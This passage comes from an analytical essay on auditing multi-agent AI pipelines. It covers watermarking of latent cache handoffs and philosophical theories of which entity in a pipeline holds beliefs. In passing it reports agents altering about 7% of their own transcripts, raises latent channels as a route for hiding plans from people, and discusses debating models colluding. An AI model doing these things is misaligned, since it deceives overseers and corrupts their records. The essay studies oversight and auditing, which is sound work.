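The tests used a pipeline of four agents. The verifier found the pattern in all 1,500 handoffs, with no false positives, though the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. The pattern had no significant effect on accuracy. In an altered cache, the verifier identified all 17 affected layers and none of the 19 others. Because the pattern depends on the input, the verifier also rejected 99.8% of genuine caches from a different query. In the parcel pipeline, it would usually reject yesterday's cache if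 the checker received it.

*KVMARK* describes an earlier check by Brito and Baquero that attached a cryptographic signature to each cache. The check accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 that had changed after signing, but a sender controlled by an attacker could sign a bad cache and pass. *KVMARK* only partly solves this problem, since an agent controlled by an attacker still has its own key. The agents on the OpenAI board had a similar one with text, and some began to sign their messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. None of these checks tests whether a message is true, so if the reader mistakes lithium batteries for alkaline ones, its cache will still carry a valid pattern.

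Latent handoffs raise the worry that agents could pass plans to each other without anyone seeing them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a LatentMAS receiver answered every question from facts that only the sender had read, and a channel that can carry a list of made-up names can presumably carry a plan. None of the audits of latent systems described so far caught agents doing this, but they tested whether messages helped with set tasks and did not look for hidden plans.

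Pierucci and colleagues reply, in effect, that text is not fully transparent either. They describe a *double opacity*. First, people lose track of what a collective is doing because so many messages combine to produce it. Second, even a clear message may put the agent that receives it into a state that the words do not reveal. They cite work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only task success. The second kind of opacity remains mostly a possibility, because Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of states for which people have no concept.

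The first kind is well documented. The agents on the OpenAI board wrote in abbreviated but readable English and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. According to OpenAI, its agents had used such boards in training since May, yet the security investigation began only in July, after their activity caused an outage. The records were also incomplete. Most transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done, some messages went through other channels, and agents had deliberately altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

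Still, Wijk and colleagues could estimate how much was missing because the board and the transcripts were both in words, so they could search one for text from the other. If the agents had exchanged caches, the investigators could have counted the messages and perhaps confirmed who sent them, but would have had no text to search for.

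## Saying what a pipeline believes

Suppose the shipping firm builds a second pipeline to answer its clerks' questions, and a clerk asks whether a parcel contains lithium batteries. A retriever finds an invoice and reports that the parcel does contain them. A checker detects that the invoice is older than the parcel and puts the chance at only 30%. A writer then answers, "The parcel contains lithium batteries." Unlike the messages in a latent pipeline, all three are in plain words, but an auditor still couldn't tell from them what the pipeline believed.

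The auditor could attribute a belief to one component, to a written memory that the components share, to the running conversation, or to the whole system. Philosophers have mostly discussed these options in the context of single chatbots and agents, but many of their arguments also apply to pipelines.

### Which entity a user addresses

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) that chatbot users are talking to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether these are real beliefs, so people who disagree about that can still discuss which entity has the quasi-beliefs.

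In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chalmers considers several candidates for the entity that holds beliefs. One is the model, the trained network that serves everyone. Two clerks could tell it opposite things about the same parcel at the same time, so it is poorly suited to hold beliefs that come from a conversation. Another is the physical instance, the model running on particular hardware. But a provider can move a conversation between servers. Several instances would then contribute to one conversation, which fails Chalmers's requirement that the entity persist. A virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation regardless of hardware, avoids this problem.

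Some conversations also switch models, for example when a provider sends a hard question to a reasoning model. Chalmers therefore favours the *thread*, a sequence of virtual instances, each inheriting the conversation's context from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* defends virtual instances even when the model changes, which means accepting that one conversation can involve several minds.

The choice between these views matters more for pipelines than for chatbots, because pipelines can change models at every handoff. If the writer receives everything the retriever and the checker wrote, the three probably form a thread. If it receives only a one-line summary, it inherits little of their context. Agents that work in parallel have no single context to inherit. LatentMAS is closer to a thread than most text pipelines, because each agent inherits the whole cache of the agents before it.

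Jonathan Birch denies that there is any such entity because the processing is distributed. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street 2026) describes his view as follows: several models may be involved in simulating one character, so no entity with a mind corresponds to that character. Keeling and Street argue that characters could have minds, which emerge in conversations with people. But their argument concerns characters with stable dispositions, and a retriever and a checker don't jointly play one character. The clerk may have the impression of a single speaker only because the writer words every answer.

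### Beliefs in a text file

The best defence of written memory is in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025). The paper concerns *language agents*, in which a program around a language model lets the model observe, remember and plan. Its main examples are the agents that Park and colleagues built for Smallville, a simulated town. The program records what an agent observes in a text file called the memory stream. The model draws general conclusions from recent entries, adds them to the file, and writes a plan for the next day.

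Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an agent with a memory stream believes P when the stream contains a sentence stating P, and desires P when the stream contains a sentence like "You desire that P". They then compare this proposal with the main theories of belief.

For dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, believing P means tending to act in ways that would get you what you want if P and your other beliefs were true. One Smallville agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them all and asked which activities they wanted. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett count a system as a believer if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, and it is hard to make sense of this agent's conversations without attributing that goal to it.

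Representationalists have stricter requirements for belief. Jerry Fodor requires states that can be true or false, that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Sentences in the memory stream can be true or false, and they affect what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have a language of thought, and that it is English. They allow that some theories, such as those that tie belief to conscious experience or to the specific workings of human cognition, give a different result.

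This is a strong argument that a written record can function as a belief, but being in the file does not make it one. In their earlier paper *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of the role the program gives it. If a programmer made the file store the opposite of every sentence and reversed it again on reading, the file would contain "this parcel has no lithium batteries" while the agent kept the parcel off planes. By their criterion, the agent would believe that the parcel has lithium batteries.

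The role also depends on retrieval. The memory stream is too long for the model to read each time, so the program ranks the entries by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · importance + w₂ · recency + w₃ · relevance

Only entries that rank high enough reach the model. Suppose all three weights are 1, and an old note that Li-ion cells are lithium batteries scores 0.9 for importance, 0.1 for recency and 0.6 for relevance, or 1.6 in total. A fresh note that the loading bay is busy scores 0.4, 1.0 and 0.3, or 1.7. If there is room for only one, the agent plans without the fact about Li-ion cells. People sometimes fail to recall things they believe, so one failure doesn't show that the agent lacks the belief. But if the note never ranks high enough when a parcel with Li-ion cells comes up, the agent stores the sentence but lacks the disposition to use it.

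On this account, the agent as a whole has the belief, even though the file alone holds the record. The belief is therefore not a whole-level state in the sense used so far. A system can believe something through one of its parts, much as Hutchins's cockpit remembers its speeds through a booklet.

Bradley, in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025), argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents give reason to doubt that they have beliefs and desires of the relevant kind. A related objection is that nothing in them is stable enough to have a belief. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, continue over time, persist from one session to the next and be consistent. A language model stores nothing between calls, its outputs are partly random,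 and small changes in wording can greatly alter them. Adding a memory, they say, only gives the model more text to read. The model itself does not change, and its next output may contradict what the memory records.

Perrier and Bennett are right about the model, but the model is only one component. The file changes, and what it contains today can affect what the agent does tomorrow, which is what we normally mean by a state. The model sometimes contradicts the file, which shows that the agent is unreliable, but the agent still has a state. Perrier and Bennett also answer the objection that people and companies vary too, by pointing out that legal practice keeps a company the same over time. A firm that fixes its pipeline's models, prompts and memory, and logs every change to them, provides something similar.

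The randomness is a more serious problem for an auditor. If the writer asserts lithium in 12 of 20 reruns with identical messages, the one answer the clerk saw is poor evidence of a settled belief. Shared memory can also make beliefs hard to attribute. Perrier and Bennett note that when two agents run on one model and their memory stores overlap, it may be unclear whether they are two agents or one. If the retriever and the checker both write to a common file, the auditor may not be able to tell whose belief a sentence expresses, even when the log shows who wrote it.

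### Recording a belief and asking for one

Some developers give an agent a separate record of what it is supposed to believe. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a forecasting agent keeps a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side, and a list of open questions, and updates them all after every search. An auditor can read the record to see how the forecast developed, but the model also receives the full message history at each step, so its next search may depend on something other than the record.

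*Belief-State Engine* (2026) addresses this gap for planning. It uses the belief state described earlier, a probability distribution over what the agent cannot see, given everything it has observed. An ideal agent needs nothing else from the history, so it makes the same choice after any two histories that give the same distribution. Suppose one parcel in ten contains lithium, so the odds are 1 to 9. A scanner reading is three times as likely if the parcel contains lithium as if it doesn't, and a mark on the label is six times as likely, independently of the reading. Together they raise the odds to 18 to 9, or 67%, whichever clue comes first. A language model that reads the history may choose differently depending on the order, so the engine computes the distribution outside the model.

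Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, also keep the belief outside the model, and they tested whether it affects what the model writes. Their agents debate a proposition. One module splits each message into claims for or against it, another scores the strength of each claim, and a fixed formula combines the scores:

L = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Here pᵢ is +1 for a supporting argument and −1 for an opposing one, and sᵢ is its strength, from 0 to 1. The weight γᵢ is called *anchoring* for arguments the agent starts with and *uptake* for those it receives later. The agent's stance, S, runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour). Suppose an agent starts with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an anchoring of 0.5, then receives an opposing argument of strength 0.9. Its stance ends at about −0.02 if its uptake is 0.5, and at about 0.12 if its uptake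 is 0.1.

The program turns S into one of ten instructions about how strongly to support or oppose the proposition, and the language model writes a reply. To test whether S has any effect, the researchers set it to values across the whole range for ten propositions. A separate model scored the replies without seeing S, and its scores correlated with S at 0.959. The recorded belief clearly drives the wording, but partly because the model is following an instruction. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues say their results don't show how a model forms beliefs when nobody imposes one. They also measured only what the agents wrote, and an agent can argue firmly for a position without acting on it.

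The engine worked less well as a model of human belief. When the researchers replayed 2,495 records of people's discussions through it, its typical error in reconstructing final opinions was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed their mind. It did much better on people who had moved in the direction of the evidence (0.395 against 0.718), but the researchers could identify those people only once they knew the outcome.

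An auditor can instead ask the agents what they believe, without interfering with them. Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ask WhAI*, using a simulated medical case of a child who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Agents playing a paediatrician, a neurologist and other specialists saw the patient in turn and wrote to a shared medical record. Between these encounters, the researchers asked each agent whether an infection had triggered the illness. They kept the questions and answers out of the agents' own messages, so asking did not disturb the discussion.

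Moore and colleagues changed only the form of the question, and the paediatrician agent's answers after the third encounter changed with it. When it had to choose between "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes", it chose "neutral". When asked to list its top ten diagnoses first, it proposed an abrupt-onset syndrome of the disputed kind. When asked for its top diagnosis and its view of that diagnosis together, it was sceptical. Two auditors who each used a different form would have reported definite but different beliefs.

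These answers never go back into the simulation, so they cannot themselves drive what the agents do. They are useful if they reflect some state that does, but Moore and colleagues did not test this. They could have checked, for example, whether agents that professed belief in an infection were more likely to order a test for one. Even that comparison could mislead. When they asked the psychiatrist agent why it had not ordered a strep test, it replied that this was the paediatrician's job, so its behaviour may have had more to do with its role than with what it believed about the infection.

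The shared medical record more plausibly guides behaviour. Early notes strongly influenced later agents even when later evidence contradicted the notes, and hiding the notes reduced this effect. The order of the specialists also mattered, but this doesn't show that agents with the same evidence reached different beliefs. Earlier specialists had requested some of the tests whose results later ones saw, so changing the order could also change the evidence.

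### When a group acts as one agent

An auditor can also study how a system responds to changes, without examining how it stores anything. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies this approach to groups. It treats a group as one agent when describing the group as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour, including its response to interventions.

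To make this precise, they compare a detailed model of the group's members with a simple model in which the group is one agent. *Causal abstraction* is a relation between two such models. Imagine making a change in the detailed model, such as a new reward for one member, working out the consequences, and translating them into the simple model's terms. Alternatively, translate the change first and work out its consequences in the simple model. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both routes always lead to the same result:

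P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V* after change ω(y))

V stands for events in the detailed model and V* for events in the simple one. The function τ translates events, and ω translates changes.

The changes can affect what Jørgensen and colleagues call mechanisms, which determine how variables get their values. Mechanisms include a member's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and the odds that an action has a certain result. An agent is a policy that responds to changes in the other mechanisms as a rational decision-maker with some goal would. In most of the paper, this means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the other members do.

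Their main example is a pair of programs from reinforcement learning, an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor chooses actions to get the highest score from the critic, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither has reward as its own goal. Suppose there are two actions, and each leads to either a good state, with a 90% chance of reward, or a bad state, with a 10% chance. Action A reaches the good state 20% of the time and action B 70% of the time. An accurate critic scores them at

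A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

B: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and the actor chooses B. If the experimenters swap the rewards of the two states, the critic's scores become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor changes to A. One agent that simply wanted reward would make the same choices both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match is exact for every setting of the odds and rewards in their version of the problem.

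The match depends on the critic learning the new rewards. If the engineers had frozen the critic before the swap, its scores would still favour B, and the actor would keep choosing B, which now earns 0.34 instead of 0.74. Describing the pair as one agent that wants reward would then lead to a false prediction.

Sharing a goal is also not enough to make two agents act as one. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair does act as one agent if each correctly expects the other to adapt to its choice.

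### What Proposition 16 rules out

A chain of language models in use resembles the frozen critic because the models' weights stay the same whatever happens around them. The paper's Proposition 16 is relevant to such chains, although Jørgensen and colleagues don't discuss frozen models.

The proposition concerns non-trivial agents. Anything, even a stone, counts as an agent if we may give it a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, because whatever it does serves that goal equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in response to at least one change in the mechanisms around it. According to the proposition, a group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model if three conditions hold: its members' policies all stay fixed whatever the other mechanisms are, every change in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model,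 and the simple model keeps all the distinctions among the inputs on which the group acts.

The proof relies on the members' policies being fixed. When something else changes, the members still respond to each input as before. The simple model represents those inputs separately, so the group's response to each also stays the same in the model's terms. The group's policy therefore doesn't change, whereas a non-trivial agent's policy would.

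If the three models in the clerk's pipeline are frozen, they seem to meet the condition on members, so connecting them cannot by itself give the pipeline this kind of agency. But the same reasoning applies to the checker alone, or to any other frozen model, so the proposition gives no reason to think the whole is less of an agent than its parts.

The proposition also allows the pipeline's answers to change when circumstances do. If the aviation authority lifts the battery ban and the new rule appears in the checker's input, the pipeline may answer differently without changing its policy, which was always to give one answer under the old rule and another under the new one. If an auditor's simple model lists only the parcel's contents, the pipeline will look as if it has changed its policy for lithium parcels. The proposition does not exclude agency in such a model, because the model merges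 inputs that the pipeline treats differently. It also doesn't cover a pipeline whose engineers retrain it or revise its prompts when results are bad, since its policies then respond to its surroundings.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this one could help rule out collusion between models that are supposed to debate each other honestly. For frozen debaters, the assurance would be weaker than it sounds, because two models could have learned to collude before anyone froze them and could keep colluding through fixed policies. The proposition would rule out new adaptation by the pair, but they could still mislead the judge.

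### Countries as agents

Few real groups will match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups came. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and its citizens disagree about the benefits and costs. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new pollution levels. They then tried to predict those levels with a model that treats each country as one agent with a single set of preferences. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to translate the citizens' preferences into their country's, and the researchers tested it on 500 others.

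| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error if nothing changed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country chooses the level with the highest total benefit to its citizens. That total has the same mathematical form as the preferences in the simple model, so the two models match exactly, and the remaining error comes from estimating the translation. The success under median voting is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent under that rule.

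Under random dictatorship, the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen decide the country's policy each time. The country behaves like a rational agent in any single round, but no fixed set of preferences describes it across rounds. A pipeline that sends each question to a randomly chosen model could have the same problem, giving answers that are each sensible without having stable beliefs as a whole.

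The comparison column is easy to beat because it assumes that the changes in preferences have no effect. A network trained to predict pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done equally well. The results show that the one-agent model predicts well under two of the rules, but not that it does so because it treats countries as agents.

### From goals to beliefs

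All of this concerns goals and agency. Jørgensen and colleagues do not say when a group believes something. The only beliefs in their framework are an agent's assumptions about who else is an agent and what those agents want, and the modeller supplies these assumptions.

A version for beliefs would need a variable in the simple model for what the group believes, such as the probability p that a parcel contains lithium. It would also need a translation from the components' states and messages to p. This translation would have to be fixed before the test, because an auditor who could choose a new one after every run could make almost any pipeline pass. New evidence would have to change p as the translation predicts, and p would have to predict the pipeline's later answers and actions. If two different sets of messages both translate to 30%, the pipeline should act the same way after either.

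Beliefs are also harder to identify than policies, because what a system does depends on its goals as well. Suppose that flying a lithium parcel costs the firm a fine of C dollars and that road transport costs D dollars extra. A pipeline that minimises expected cost chooses road when

p × C > D

If D is $50, a pipeline that puts the chance of lithium at 50% and the fine at $200 chooses road, and so does one that puts them at 10% and $1,000. A single choice cannot distinguish between them. The auditor can work out p by telling the pipeline the fine and raising D, the extra cost of road transport, until the pipeline switches to air. If the fine is $1,000 and the pipeline switches at $300, its choices fit a probability of 30%. This assumes that the pipeline chooses only on cost and calculates correctly, and the auditor would have to test both assumptions.

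Even a successful test would not show that p is a state of the whole pipeline. If only the writer calculates p, a model of the writer will predict the choices equally well, and Rupert would see no reason to attribute a further belief to the pipeline.

### The clerk's answer

In the clerk's case, the retriever reported lithium, the checker put the chance at 30%, and the writer asserted lithium without mentioning any doubt. The candidates for the holder of the belief give different results:

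| Candidate | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Retriever | It reported lithium |
| Checker | It gave lithium a 30% chance |
| Writer | It asserted lithium, and may or may not have a matching internal state |
| Shared memory | Lithium, doubt or both, depending on which entries the writer reads |
| Conversation | If the writer received everything, one thread that contains a doubt and then an assertion without it |
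| Whole pipeline, by prediction | Nothing until the auditor changes the messages or the stakes |

If the shared memory contains both reports, a simple reading of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal would give the pipeline two conflicting beliefs. Their emphasis on the role of stored sentences gives a better result, because if the program retrieves only the invoice and the retriever's report, the doubt is stored but plays no part in producing the answer. A separate store like the Belief Engine's would combine the two reports into one stance. If that stance were against lithium but the writer asserted lithium anyway, the auditor would learn that the store did not control the answer.

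To apply the predictive standard, the auditor can keep the retriever's report and replace the checker's message. One replacement might agree with the retriever, and another might state that the invoice belongs to a different parcel. If the answer is the same in 20 reruns with each message, the writer probably isn't using the checker. If only the message about a different parcel changes the answer, the writer uses the checker, but 30% did not stop it from making a flat assertion. Replacing the retriever's report with one of alkaline batteries would show how much the answer depends on the retriever.

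The auditor can also ask the pipeline to choose between road and air at different prices. If it switches at $300 when the fine is $1,000, it behaves as though the chance of lithium were 30%, although its answer to the clerk contained no such doubt. Its words and its choices would then lead to different predictions. The auditor should report both rather than average them, because the average would match neither what the pipeline said nor what it chose.

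An auditor who has read only the trace can report that the retriever found lithium on an old invoice, that the checker gave it a 30% chance, and that the answer included the lithium but not the doubt. After the replacement tests, the auditor can add which messages changed the answer, in how many reruns, and under which version of the pipeline. "The pipeline treats the retriever's report as true whatever the checker writes" is a fair summary if the tests support it. "The pipeline believed the parcel contained lithium" is acceptable only as shorthand for such findings. The disagreement between the retriever and the checker doesn't make the pipeline one inconsistent believer, any more than the two incoherent election forecasts did.

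The checker had information that the invoice was unreliable, and the firm could have found it in the log. But if the writer never received the checker's message, the doubt could not affect the answer. Reporting that the system knew the invoice was unreliable would then obscure the missing handoff, which the firm needs to know about.
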